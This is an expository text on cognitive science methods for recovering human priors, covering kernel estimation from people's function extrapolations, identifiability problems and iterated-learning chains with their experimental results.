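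The method requires separate predictions from several people, because a kernel describes how outputs at different inputs vary together, and averaging the predictions removes that variation. Wilson and colleagues tested the method on predictions simulated from a known kernel. From a single set of predictions, they recovered the kernel's rapid wiggles but missed its long-range structure. With more sets, the estimate approached the kernel that had generated the predictions, not the different kernel that had generated the training data. This matters because the method is meant to measure the learner rather than the problem.

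Twenty people then extrapolated five functions in sequence, followed by the first one again. The functions came from a kernel whose correlations fade slowly with distance. People's extrapolations of the first function varied a great deal. By the last, they were more consistent, and the kernel estimated from them was closer to the true one. But its correlations between distant inputs were still too high, which means people treated the data as more informative about distant outputs than it was. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a strong prior. An RBF kernel fitted to the training data gave correlations that were too low, because they fade too quickly with distance to match functions like these.

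A second group of 10 people continued functions that combined a complex repeating pattern with a linear trend. They came to expect linear trends, and their predictions became more alike as the series went on. Ten people is a small sample for estimating a table of correlations, so this result mainly shows that the method can detect such a change.

In another experiment, 40 people extrapolated a sawtooth and a step function. Both have abrupt jumps, which standard kernels handle badly. Wilson and colleagues used a computer to sort the sawtooth answers into three clusters, in one of which people had continued the sawtooth pattern. New functions drawn from the kernel estimated for that cluster also continued it, while the predictions of a flexible kernel trained only on the data points soon returned to the average. For the step function, they selected answers that had taken between 50 and 200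 seconds and varied by no more than 3 units. These looked like plausible steps, while the other answers oscillated rapidly. A kernel estimated from answers selected in this way describes only the people who found the pattern.

Wilson and colleagues also tested preferences for simplicity more directly, by showing people five data points with seven curves through them, some smoother than others, and collecting 200 rankings. The curve that was most probable under a Gaussian process came first in 37% of the rankings, more often than even the function that had generated the data. People seldom put the wigglier curves first, and they penalized overly smooth curves less than the Gaussian process did.

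The same method could in principle reveal the biases of any system that makes predictions, including a neural network. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* applies a similar comparison of kernels to language models.

### Building functions from parts

A kernel estimated from people's answers may fit those answers but be hard to interpret. *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2016) proposed that people build complicated functions from a few simple ones. Its model starts with a linear kernel, an RBF kernel and a periodic kernel, which favours repeating functions, and combines up to three of them by addition or multiplication. For example, adding the linear and periodic kernels gives functions that repeat around a rising or falling trend. Multiplying the periodic kernel by the RBF kernel gives a cycle that gradually changes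 shape.

They compared this compositional model with an RBF kernel and with a *spectral mixture*, a flexible kernel that can approximate many patterns without building them from explicit parts. In the first experiment, 52 people saw 20 functions generated by compositional kernels and chose which of three continuations, one from each model, best completed each curve.

| Origin of the functions | Compositional | Spectral mixture | RBF |
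|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional kernels | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Spectral mixture | 68% | 32% | not offered |

The first result alone would be weak evidence, because the functions were made compositionally, which favored the compositional model. The experiment in the second row removed that advantage by showing another 65 people functions that came from a spectral mixture. They still preferred the compositional continuation about two times out of three.

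When people choose between finished curves, they may partly be picking the one that looks tidier, so Schulz and colleagues also asked 36 people to draw the functions. When people had to extrapolate, their drawings were on average 84 units from the compositional model's predictions, 98 from the RBF model's and 110 from the spectral mixture's. When they had to interpolate, the compositional and RBF models did about equally well (58 and 56 units). The evidence for a compositional prior therefore comes mainly from extrapolation, where the prior has the most influence.

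### Expectations change with the functions people have just met

The 20 people in the kernel experiment changed their predictions over the course of only six functions, so a measured prior may not be stable. Li, Callaway and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning to Learn Functions* by having two groups practise on different functions and then take the same test. During practice, each person predicted one hidden point on each of ten graphs and saw the correct answer. They got no feedback during the test.

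In the first experiment, with 81 people, both groups practised on the same curves, but one group saw them 50 units higher on the graph. On identical test data, that group's predictions were about 7 units higher. In the second experiment, 105 people practised on functions with either a rising or a falling trend. The test graphs showed a single point, which gives no information about slope. People who had practised on rising functions gave lower answers to the left of the point and higher answers to the right than those who had practised on falling ones.

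The third experiment varied the smoothness of the functions that its 100 participants practised on. One group practised on functions with a length scale of 2 and the other on functions with a length scale of 11. The first group's predictions tended to return to the average away from the data, while the second group's continued the curve smoothly. On some test graphs, the answers within a group formed two clusters, one near the average and one along the continued curve. A Gaussian process with a single fixed length scale cannot produce these two clusters.

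Li and colleagues explain these changes by adding a level to the model. The learner has a prior over the kernel's settings as well as over functions, and updates it after each graph:

p(θ | all graphs so far) ∝ p(θ) × p(graph 1 | θ) × p(graph 2 | θ) × …

The updated distribution then serves as the prior for the next function. This model captured the direction of the changes, but in the first two experiments it predicted larger differences between the groups than people showed. Simple heuristics, such as giving more weight to recent values, did about as well in those experiments. The Gaussian process clearly beat the alternatives only for smoothness.

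Ten graphs were enough to shift people's answers, so an experiment with many trials partly measures expectations it created itself. The shift was modest, about a seventh of the 50-unit difference in the first experiment, but the visible test data would have limited it even in an ideal learner.

### When a wrong noise model looks like a wrong prior

All these methods recover a prior only by assuming a likelihood and a rule for turning the posterior into an answer. Suppose two learners expect a slope of 1, and the training data suggest a slope of 2. If τ² is the variance of a learner's prior on the slope and σ² is the variance of the error the learner assumes in the evidence, the best estimate is

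(σ² × 1 + τ² × 2) / (σ² + τ²)

The first learner has τ² = 1 and σ² = 1. The second has a weaker prior, τ² = 4, but trusts the data less, σ² = 4. Both answer 1.5. A researcher who assumes that σ² is 1 for everyone will conclude that the second learner's prior has a variance of 1, a quarter of its true value. The researcher can't detect the mistake by giving the learners more training data of the same kind, because this reduces σ² by the same factor for both and their answers stay equal.

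The difficulty is general. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, point out that multiplying the prior by some function of the true value and dividing the likelihood by the same function leaves every answer unchanged. A change in the *loss function*, which is the cost the person attaches to each possible error, can also offset the change in the prior. Researchers can separate these components only by restricting their possible forms or by measuring some of them independently.

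Acerbi and colleagues simulated experiments in which they knew the true prior. In one, simulated observers reproduced time intervals of about half a second to just over a second. The inferred prior was much too narrow, because the analysis did not correctly separate noise in perceiving the interval from noise in the response movement. Doubling the trials in one condition and dropping the other helped only slightly. Fixing the movement noise at its true value, as if a separate experiment had measured it, removed most of the problem. In a second simulation, about the speed of moving objects, they recovered the prior fairly well without such a measurement, so how serious the problem is depends on the task.

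Varying the noise is another remedy. If an experimenter adds scatter with a variance of 4 to the evidence, and both learners in the example above allow for it, the first now answers 1.17 and the second 1.33. *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* (Wei and Hahn, 2024) reached a similar conclusion for a large family of models. The prior can be recovered when the loss function is known. When the loss function is unknown, the two can be confounded, but responses at several noise levels separate them. According to *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, the experimenter does not need to know how much noise each condition adds, as long as the amounts differ and there are enough trials.

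These results concern judgments of single quantities, and the function-learning studies described here did not vary noise for this purpose. In their extended model, Lucas and colleagues set the noise variance to 0.01 for the difficulty and extrapolation tasks but to 0.001 for the overlapping relationships and iterated learning tasks. They caution that their model assumes perfect memory, so a high noise setting may partly reflect forgetting. This matters in practice because León Villagrá and colleagues found a drift towards y = x when people had to rely on memory.

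The response rule matters just as much for the method of Wilson and colleagues, which treats people as *samplers*, who choose each function with a probability equal to its posterior probability. If people are instead *maximizers*, who always choose the most probable function, their answers vary because people differ and respond imprecisely. The method would then treat that variation as uncertainty in a shared posterior and estimate the wrong kernel. Wilson and colleagues presented the data as graphs, which reduces memory errors but does not determine which rule people follow.

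A good fit also does not establish that people carry out Bayesian calculations. Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), argue that the broad claim that cognition is Bayesian is difficult to falsify, and propose testing whether people explicitly use Bayes' rule. Lucas and colleagues do not claim that people do, and think a process much like EXAM could produce the behaviour that their prior describes.

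## Why a chain of learners can reveal their prior

To infer a prior from people's predictions, a researcher must first propose a family of priors. *Iterated learning* avoids this step. Each learner in a chain studies data from the previous learner, chooses a hypothesis, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. The researcher supplies only the *seed*, the data for the first learner.

Simon Kirby introduced this model in 2001 to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, proved that if the learners are Bayesian and meet a few other conditions, the hypotheses in the chain end up distributed according to the learners' prior, whatever the seed.

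### A chain with two hypotheses

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and two signals, a and b. A learner who holds A sends a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. A learner who holds B does the reverse. All the learners give A a prior probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Each receives one signal, works out the posterior, picks a hypothesis and sends one signal to the next learner.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of A is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, after signal a, and 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, after signal b. The learners sample from the posterior, so they choose A with these probabilities.

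Suppose we run 1,000 such chains, and in one generation 800 learners hold A and 200 hold B, matching the prior. On average, these learners send the following signals.

| Learners | Send a | Send b |
|---|---|---|
| 800 who hold A | 720 | 80 |
| 200 who hold B | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 740 | 260 |

In the next generation, 740 learners receive signal a and choose A with probability 720/740, so on average 720 of them hold A. The 260 who receive signal b choose A with probability 80/260, which adds another 80. The result is again 800 learners who hold A and 200 who hold B. The prior is therefore a *stationary distribution* of this chain, meaning that once the chain reaches it, the distribution stays the same from one generation to the next.

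The numbers match because receivers sample from the posterior. When the senders' hypotheses follow the prior, the posterior probability of A after signal a is the proportion of A-holders among those who sent that signal, so the receivers reproduce this proportion.

If the chains start elsewhere, they move towards the prior. After a learner who holds A, the next one holds A with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308, or about 0.906. After a learner who holds B, the probability is about 0.374. If a proportion x of the chains hold A in one generation, the proportion in the next is 0.906x + 0.374(1 − x), which we can rewrite as

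next proportion − 0.8 = 0.53 × (x − 0.8)

Each generation thus multiplies the seed's remaining influence by about 0.53. The table gives the probability that a learner holds A, both when the first learner held A and when the first learner held B.

| Generations later | First learner held A | First learner held B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
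| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Learners in a single chain keep switching between A and B no matter how long the chain runs, and the prior appears only in the proportion of learners who hold each. A researcher needs either many chains or one very long one to estimate the prior.

### The general proof

The same argument works for any set of hypotheses and any kind of data. The hypotheses form a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. To find the probability that learner n picks hypothesis h, we add up all the ways it can happen. The previous learner held some hypothesis h′ and produced some data d, and learner n then picked h after seeing d:

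p(hₙ = h) = Σ_d p(h | d) Σ_h′ p(d | h′) p(hₙ₋₁ = h′)

Suppose the previous learner's hypothesis follows the prior, so that p(hₙ₋₁ = h′) is p(h′). The inner sum is then Σ p(d | h′) p(h′), which is the denominator of Bayes' rule, the overall probability p(d) of the data. Replacing p(h | d) by its value under Bayes' rule gives

p(hₙ = h) = Σ_d [p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)] × p(d) = p(h) Σ_d p(d | h) = p(h)

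The two p(d) terms cancel, and the last sum is one because it adds the probabilities of all possible data under a given hypothesis. So learner n's hypothesis also follows the prior.

This shows that a chain stays at the prior once it is there. By a standard theorem, a Markov chain with finitely many states approaches a single stationary distribution from any starting point if every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle through states at fixed intervals. Under these conditions, the chain of learners therefore approaches the prior. The two-hypothesis chain would violate the first condition if signals were never wrong, because each learner would adopt the previous learner's hypothesis and the last hypothesis would depend only on the seed.

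The proof doesn't depend on how much data each learner sees or how noisy the data are. This is useful because noise makes it hard to infer a prior from single answers. The two hypothetical learners with prior variances of 1 and 4 gave the same slope estimate because the second trusted the data less. In chains of samplers like them, the slopes would eventually vary around 1, with a variance of 1 in the first chain and 4 in the second.

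### The chain as a Gibbs sampler

Griffiths and Kalish also pointed out that a chain of samplers performs *Gibbs sampling*, a method statisticians already knew for drawing random pairs from a joint distribution that is hard to draw from directly. The statistician fixes one quantity, draws the other from its distribution given the first, then swaps their roles and repeats. After enough rounds, the pairs follow the joint distribution. In iterated learning, each learner draws a hypothesis given the data and then data given the hypothesis, so the pairs (d, h) end up following p(d | h) p(h). Results about Gibbs sampling therefore apply to iterated learning, including the finding that the distance from the final distribution shrinks geometrically, as it does in the example.

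The data also settle into a stable distribution, the one a learner would produce by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and then drawing data from that hypothesis. In the example, 74% of signals end up being a, although 80% of learners hold A. A researcher who sees only the signals therefore sees a noisy version of the prior.

This result about data holds even if learners don't commit to one hypothesis. A learner could instead weight all the hypotheses by their posterior probabilities and draw a response from the mixture, and the responses would have the same distribution. But the proof does not cover learners who always answer with the average prediction, like the one in the arousal example who answered 226.

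### Learners who always pick the best hypothesis

With maximizers, which always pick the more probable hypothesis, the chain no longer reveals the prior of 0.8. After signal b, the posterior probability of A is 0.31, so a maximizer picks B. After signal a, it picks A. Since signals are wrong 10% of the time in both directions, the chain ends up split evenly between A and B.

If signals are right only 70% of the time, the posterior probability of A after signal b is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. A maximizer now picks A after either signal, so every learner after the seed holds A.

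| Signal accuracy | Samplers, final share of A | Samplers, seed factor | Maximizers, final share of A | Maximizers, seed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who mistook these maximizers for samplers would conclude in one case that they had no preference and in the other that they considered B impossible.

The even split depends on every signal distinguishing A from B. Griffiths and Kalish also analysed two languages that agree about some objects, so that some data are uninformative. If half the data are uninformative and the rest are 90% accurate, maximizers pick A whenever the data are uninformative, and A's final share rises to 92%. This share is the same for any prior probability of A between 0.5 and 0.9, so the chain shows which hypothesis the learners favour but not how strongly they favour it.

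Griffiths and Kalish simulated a larger case, in which a language assigns one of four utterances to each of four meanings. Four of the languages were compositional, meaning that each part of an utterance stood for a part of the meaning, and 256 were arbitrary mappings. Samplers used each type about as often as its prior probability. When the compositional languages together had half the prior probability, maximizers who each saw only one or two examples used only these languages. When they together had 1%, maximizers never used them, because each compositional language had the same mapping as one of the arbitrary languages, which had a slightly higher prior probability (0.39% against 0.25%).

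A small preference can therefore have a large effect. In their 2006 conference paper *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths considered languages that put each of four meanings into one of four classes, much as verbs fall into different conjugations. A fully regular language uses one class for all four meanings, and a fully irregular one uses a different class for each. The learners' prior made any given regular language only about 1.7 times as probable as any given irregular one. Adding up all the languages of each type gives the following shares.

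| Distribution | Fully regular | Fully irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| Maximizers, 10 examples each | 58% | 0.08% |
| Maximizers, 6 examples each | 70% | 0.03% |
| Maximizers, 3 examples each | 84% | 0% |

Here the exaggeration grows when learners see fewer examples. With only three examples, at least one meaning is missing, so several languages fit the data equally well. A maximizer always picks the one with the highest prior probability, even if its advantage is small, whereas a sampler would then pick it only slightly more often than the others.

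Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths extended this analysis in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007). According to *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, they compared a relatively strong preference for regularity with one so weak that all languages had almost the same prior probability, and both produced the same final distribution. They inferred that if the strength of an innate bias has no effect on the languages people end up speaking, natural selection may not be able to act on it. When a chain is used to measure priors, a strong regularity at its end may therefore come from learners who barely prefer it.

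Griffiths and Kalish explain the behaviour of maximizers in general terms using *expectation-maximization* (EM), an algorithm for fitting a model when some relevant quantities are unobserved. EM alternates between estimating those quantities from the current hypothesis and choosing the hypothesis that best fits the estimates. A variant called stochastic EM replaces the estimate with a single random draw. A chain of maximizers works the same way, because each learner draws data from its hypothesis and the next learner picks the best hypothesis for those data.

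EM normally has real observations to fit as well. A chain has none, because the data passed along it serve as the unobserved quantities, so only the prior is left to maximize. The hypotheses should therefore cluster around the peak of the prior, and spread out more widely the more often they change between generations. This is only a rough guide, since Griffiths and Kalish knew of no exact results for stochastic EM with discrete hypotheses, and there is no peak in the chain that splits evenly between A and B.

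Whether people are closer to samplers or to maximizers is an empirical question. Griffiths and Kalish cite *probability matching* as evidence for sampling. In many experiments, people choose options about as often as those options turn out to be right. But someone might match probabilities when guessing which light on a panel will come on and still settle on the single best rule when learning a function or a language.

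### Learners with different priors

The proof also requires everyone in the chain to have the same prior. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found in *When extremists win* that a chain of people with different priors does not reveal their average prior.

In one simulation, samplers see ten sentences of an artificial language, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and then produce ten of their own. Weakly biased learners start as if they had seen three sentences, two of which followed the rule. Strongly biased learners start as if they had seen eleven, one of which followed it. A chain of only weakly biased learners settles at 67% rule-following sentences and a chain of only strongly biased learners at 9%, as their priors imply. A chain with equal numbers of both settles at 27%, below the 38% average of the two priors.

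The arithmetic shows why. On average, a learner's output combines its prior expectation with what it has just seen. For weakly biased learners the prior counts for 3 of 13 sentences, or 23%, and for strongly biased learners it counts for 11 of 21, or 52%. The chain settles where the two pulls balance:

(23 × 67% + 52 × 9%) / (23 + 52) ≈ 27%

In the mixed chain, weakly biased learners produce 36% rule-following sentences, far below the 67% they expect. Strongly biased learners move much less, from 9% to 17.5%. Giving every learner more data makes the imbalance worse, because it weakens the influence of a weak prior faster than that of a strong one.

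A small minority with a strong bias can pull a chain away from the population's average prior. In another simulation, 95% of the learners had no preference about the rule and 5% strongly expected it. The chain reached almost 80% rule-following sentences, although the average prior expectation was only about 52%. When the learners were maximizers, nearly everyone followed the rule by the hundredth generation. If equally strong biases pull in opposite directions, the chain can still match the average prior, but even then it shows less variety than the population's priors.

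Navarro and colleagues also simulated chains using real answers from 320 people, some in the United States and some at an Australian university. Each person heard a randomly chosen name from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics but had been drinking, then said who they thought would be prime minister after Australia's 2016 election. Sixty percent of the Americans repeated the friend's suggestion, while the Australians tended to choose Malcolm Turnbull whatever they had heard. In the simulated chains, each answer became the next person's advice. Turnbull became the most common answer once Australians made up about 10% to 20% of a chain.

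The all-American chains settled at 42% for Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister, although other Americans gave him only a 23% chance when asked directly for probabilities. So even a chain of people from one group can differ from the beliefs that group reports, perhaps because Americans differ among themselves or because they do not sample. Navarro and colleagues are sceptical of using chains to measure individual biases without an independent check that people share them.

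### Learners who misjudge their data

The learners must also know the true likelihood, but communication can be noisy. In the two-hypothesis chain, the 10% of errors can arise either when one learner sends a signal or when the next perceives it, as long as the learners assume the correct error rate.

Navarro and colleagues give an example of learners who mistake the previous learner's answer for independent evidence. Twelve jurors hear the same trial and vote in turn on a notepad, where each can make out the previous vote from the dents in the paper. Before seeing that vote, each juror gives the plaintiff's case a probability of 0.6. The juror then treats the vote as new evidence that is right 90% of the time, samples a verdict from the posterior and writes it down. A long chain of such jurors votes for the plaintiff 67% of the time, rather than 60%.

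The jurors assume 10% noise between a belief and a vote, but they add no noise when they write down the belief they sampled. If they added the noise they assume, the beliefs would settle at 0.6. All twelve jurors share one prior and sample faithfully from their posteriors, so the modest shift from 0.6 comes only from the wrong likelihood.

Learning from several people at once can have a much larger effect. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated a very large population of samplers with a prior of 0.6 for one of two grammars. When each learner took all its data from one random member of the previous generation, 60% of the population ended up with that grammar, matching a result Griffiths and Kalish had proved for such populations. But when each learner heard three utterances that could come from different speakers, one grammar took over almost completely.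 The grammar favoured by the prior reached 98% if both began equally common, but lost if it began below about 45%.

Smith's learners must choose a single grammar, and they assume that all three utterances came from one speaker. They therefore treat a two-to-one split as strong evidence for the grammar behind the two utterances. As a result, learners adopt the majority grammar more often than its share of the population, and its lead grows with each generation. Smith suggests that learners might behave differently if they recognized that their data came from different people.

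### Short chains and the seed test

Even when every other condition holds, the chain has to be long enough for the seed's influence to fade. In the two-hypothesis example, that influence falls below 1% of its initial size after 8 generations. This takes 33 generations if each learner sees three signals instead of one, and 74 if each sees one signal that is 99% accurate. More data or more accurate data help each learner recover the previous learner's hypothesis, so the seed's influence lasts longer. A chain of samplers therefore reaches the prior faster when each learner sees few data or noisy data.

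Researchers can test for this problem by starting chains from very different seeds. If the seeds have lost their influence, each hypothesis should be about as common at the end of chains from one seed as from another. If the final frequencies differ reliably between seeds, either the chains were too short or they can get stuck in different states, as in Smith's populations. The test needs many chains. In the example, the probability of A after three generations is still 0.83 from one seed and 0.68 from the other. With 20 chains from each seed, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.13, so an experiment of that size could easily miss the real difference of 0.15.

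A chain must pass the seed test before its results can be read as a prior, but passing is not enough. Maximizers with 90% accurate signals end up evenly split from either seed, and those with 70% accurate signals all hold A after one generation. The mixed population settles at 27% and the jurors at 67% from any starting point. All of these chains would pass the test and give the wrong prior. The test can show that a chain has reached its stationary distribution, but inferring the prior from that distribution also requires the right assumptions about the learners.

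Changing how much data each learner sees can test those assumptions. If the learners are samplers with one shared prior and an accurate likelihood, their hypotheses should settle at the same distribution whether they see three examples or ten, though more slowly with ten. In Dowman and colleagues' simulations of maximizers, the same change lowered the share of fully regular languages from 84% to 58%.

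## Chains of people: functions, quantities and memories

A chain of samplers provably ends at their shared prior, but the proof doesn't show whether people learn as samplers do. In 2007 Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this with a task for which people's preferences were already fairly well known. People learn increasing straight lines faster than any other function, so if chains of people recover their prior, most chains should end at such a line.

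The learners were 288 psychology undergraduates. As in the arousal task, they saw one bar (here blue and horizontal), set a second (red and vertical) as their prediction, and then saw the correct answer. Both scales ran from 1 to 100, and a student who was more than 5 units off had to correct the red bar before going on. Training consisted of 50 different blue bars, each shown once. The test had 50 more trials without feedback, half with blue bars from training and half with new ones. The student's 50 test answers then became the training data for the next student, who did not know where they came from.

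Kalish and colleagues used four seeds: the increasing line y = x, the decreasing line y = 101 − x, a U-shaped curve, and random pairs of numbers. Each seed started eight families of nine generations. By the end, 28 of the 32 families were producing an increasing line and three were producing a decreasing line, while one had not settled. Even random pairs usually turned into an increasing line within a few generations.

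All eight families that started with the increasing line kept it. More informatively, 20 of the other 24 reached it. Decreasing lines were the only serious alternative, appearing for at least one generation in 11 families, including all eight that started with one.

The final count, 28 of 32 families with increasing lines and 3 with decreasing ones, is not a reliable estimate of the prior. Two of the three families that ended with a decreasing line had also started with one, so the seed may still have had some influence. Once a chain has reached its stationary distribution, switches from increasing to decreasing lines should be about as common as switches the other way. The eight families seeded with the increasing line kept it throughout, which suggests that switches away from it are rare, but eight families are too few to show how rare. Kalish and colleagues cautioned that confirming convergence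 and mapping the stationary distribution in detail would take significantly more data.

### The same task in Amsterdam

Ferdinand and Zuidema, in *An experiment in iterated function learning*, repeated the task online and started every chain with random pairs. Five of their eight chains reached an increasing line, after 2.4 generations on average. The other three had not clearly settled, although one seemed to be moving toward a decreasing line. The chains were short, with 32 people across all eight, so the lower success rate is weak evidence against the original result.

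In a second version, Ferdinand and Zuidema told participants that some of the training pairs were random. If people trust the data less, their prior should have more influence and the chains should settle sooner. Three of seven chains reached an increasing line and one a decreasing line, after two generations on average. With so few chains, Ferdinand and Zuidema could not tell whether the instruction had made a difference. But one participant reported trying many ideas without success, remembering the instruction, and going back to a first guess that one bar shrinks as the other grows.

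In comments after the experiment, some people said they suspected that the red bar should be either double or half the length of the blue one but couldn't decide which, so they switched between the two rules at random to get at least some answers right. Others divided the blue bars into groups by length and used a different rule for each group. Several had no idea what the relationship was and made the red bar as long as the blue one, which produces an increasing line. The chains alone therefore can't show whether someone expected an increasing line or copied the blue bar because they didn't know what else to do.

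Ferdinand and Zuidema also ran one chain of nine graduate students in logic and cognitive science, who knew that the experiment was about learning functions. This chain did not settle on a line. The first student wavered between doubling and halving, and the next two concluded that both rules applied. Later students passed on functions with separate rules for different ranges, and the last two reported using the same rules. These students may have had a different prior, or they may have paid closer attention and remembered more. One chain is not enough to tell which, but either possibility is a reason not to assume that the increasing line is the end point for everyone.

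### Words and coins

The bias in the function chains was strong enough to see in single learners, who picked up some functions more easily than others. In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) used chains to find a bias that was almost invisible in single learners. They asked whether people expect both names to be in regular use when an object has two, or expect one to dominate.

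Their model describes these expectations with a *beta distribution*, a family of priors over a proportion. In its symmetrical form the distribution has one setting, a. If a is below 1, the prior is U-shaped and the learner expects one name to be used nearly all the time. If a is above 1, the prior is bell-shaped and the learner expects a fairly even split. At exactly 1, all proportions are equally likely. After hearing the first name x times out of N, the learner's average estimate of its share is

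(x + a) / (N + 2a)

Suppose a learner has heard the first name three times out of ten. The learner's estimate is 30% if a is 0.026, 33% if a is 1 and 39% if a is 4.38. The priors for a = 0.026 and a = 1 are very different, but the estimates differ by only three percentage points.

In the first experiment, 30 students saw six objects ten times each, with one of two invented names each time. In the test they chose a name for each object ten times. They chose names that had appeared 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times out of ten an average of 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5.0 times, respectively. Only six students stuck to one name for each object. On this evidence, people seem to reproduce the proportions they have seen.

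The second experiment ran the same task in ten families of five generations each. By the fourth generation, every student in every family was using one name per object. The best-fitting model in which learners sample their estimates had a = 0.026, an extremely U-shaped prior under which about 93% of objects would get the same name ten times out of ten. A model in which learners always use their single best estimate fitted less well but also gave a strongly U-shaped prior (a = 0.045).

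Chance could produce some of this regularity even if learners had no preference for it. If learners only copy proportions with some random error, one name will eventually drop out, and nobody will be able to bring it back. But this process is slow. Variety can be measured as the probability that two namings of the same object use different names. For samplers with the fitted prior and an even starting split, this probability would still be almost half its original value after four generations, whereas among the students it had fallen to zero. The students therefore regularized faster than the fitted model predicts, perhaps because some of them favoured the more common name.

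Reali and Griffiths ran ten more families with coin flips to check that chains do not always push proportions to the extremes. Each person watched ten flips and predicted ten more. The first person in each family saw nine heads and one tail or the reverse, because the experimenter secretly switched to a coin with two identical sides. In nine families, the predictions moved back towards an even split, and the fitted value of a was 4.38. In the tenth, the first person predicted ten tails, and later generations kept predicting extreme results. A mixed prior with 95% of its weight on fair coins and 5% on a U-shaped component fitted better. This makes sense if people usually assume a coin is fair but conclude that it is rigged after a long run of tails.

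The two tasks differed in memory load as well as subject, since the students had to keep track of six pairs of names but only one coin. Reali and Griffiths suggest that the preference for regularity could come from limited memory as well as from expectations about language. According to Smith (2022), in *Online Experiments for Language Scientists*, a later experiment by Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith separated these two factors. People tracked either one or six sets of frequencies, using linguistic or non-linguistic material, and both language and a heavier memory load made them regularize more. The prior that a chain recovers can therefore depend on how many things people have to remember at once.

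### Quantities whose true distribution is known

For functions and names, nobody knows what the prior should look like, so the chains' results are hard to check. In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) chose quantities whose real distributions are on record, such as lifespans, film takings and the lengths of pharaohs' reigns. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had already found that people's average predictions of such quantities were close to what the real distributions imply. But each person had answered only one question per quantity, and Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out that the average could seem to reflect good knowledge of the distribution even if each person remembered only two examples.

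Lewandowsky and colleagues therefore ran each chain within a single person. The first question might be to what age a man who is now 39 will live. If the answer was 78, a computer picked a random age up to 78 and later asked about a man of that age. Each of 35 people answered 20 such questions for each of eight quantities, in mixed order.

This procedure distinguishes the two accounts. Suppose someone remembers two lifespans, 70 and 89, and always answers with the smallest one above the age in question. Once that person has answered 70, every later question concerns an age of 70 or less, so every later answer is also 70. A person who knows the whole distribution keeps giving different answers, and gives higher ones for higher ages.

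The table shows the slope of people's answers over the last ten trials, meaning how much their answers rose for each unit increase in the number they were given. The other columns give the typical gap between the distribution of people's answers and the distribution each model predicted, in the units of each quantity. The model with two memories predicts a slope of zero for almost everyone.

| Quantity | Average slope | Gap, Bayesian model | Gap, two memories |
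|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings (millions of dollars) | 0.86 | 34.6 | 125.2 |
| Length of poems (lines) | 0.65 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Lifespan (years) | 0.22 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Pharaohs' reigns (years) | 0.82 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Film running times (minutes) | 0.13 | 10.7 | 18.6 |
| Cake baking times (minutes) | 0.22 | 7.0 | 10.9 |

All six slopes were reliably above zero. The low slopes for lifespans and running times are consistent with the Bayesian model, which predicts nearly constant answers until the given number approaches the average. The model with two memories fit slightly better than the Bayesian model for poems and lifespans but much worse for most of the rest. Lewandowsky and colleagues left out the length of marriages because it differs between the United States and Australia, where the participants lived. They also left out telephone waiting times because they had no suitable records.

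The chains also settled in different places for different quantities, which rules out the explanation that tired people drift towards whatever answer is easiest. But the final answers matched the real figures imperfectly, with a different spread for pharaohs and film takings and a differently shaped distribution for running times and cakes. Differences between seeds disappeared within four trials, but this was a weak test because each seed had only about seven people and the threshold for counting a difference as real was strict.

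This is some of the best evidence that chains can recover what people know, because the results can be checked against an outside standard. But it doesn't show separately that people have accurate priors and that they sample. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that they observed neither directly, and conclude only that people behave as if both were true.

### How strong people expect causes to be

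A recovered prior can also be checked by using it to predict new judgments. Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, did this for beliefs about cause and effect. In their main task, people imagined testing whether a protein switches on a gene. The model has two strengths, w₀ for everything else that might switch the gene on and w₁ for the protein. The probability that the gene is on is

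without the protein: w₀

with the protein: 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

For example, if w₀ is 0.3 and w₁ is 0.7, the gene is on in 30% of cases without the protein and 79% of cases with it.

Each person saw results for 16 DNA fragments without the protein and 16 with it. They then estimated how many of 100 untreated fragments would have the gene on, and how many of 100 fragments with the gene off would switch on after exposure to the protein. A computer used the answers as the new w₀ and w₁ to generate the next results. All 432 participants completed four chains of 12 steps, half of them for proteins that switch genes on and half for proteins that switch them off.

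By the third step, the estimates of w₁ no longer depended on their starting values, and they ended at about 80 out of 100 in both groups. People evidently expected the protein to have a strong effect. The estimates of w₀ did not converge. For proteins that switch genes on, they averaged 59 after 12 steps in chains that had started high and 40 in chains that had started low. Yeung and Griffiths calculated that w₀ would need about 30 steps to converge, or 120 trials per person, and boredom might affect the answers by then. Their recovered prior is therefore more trustworthy for the protein than for the background.

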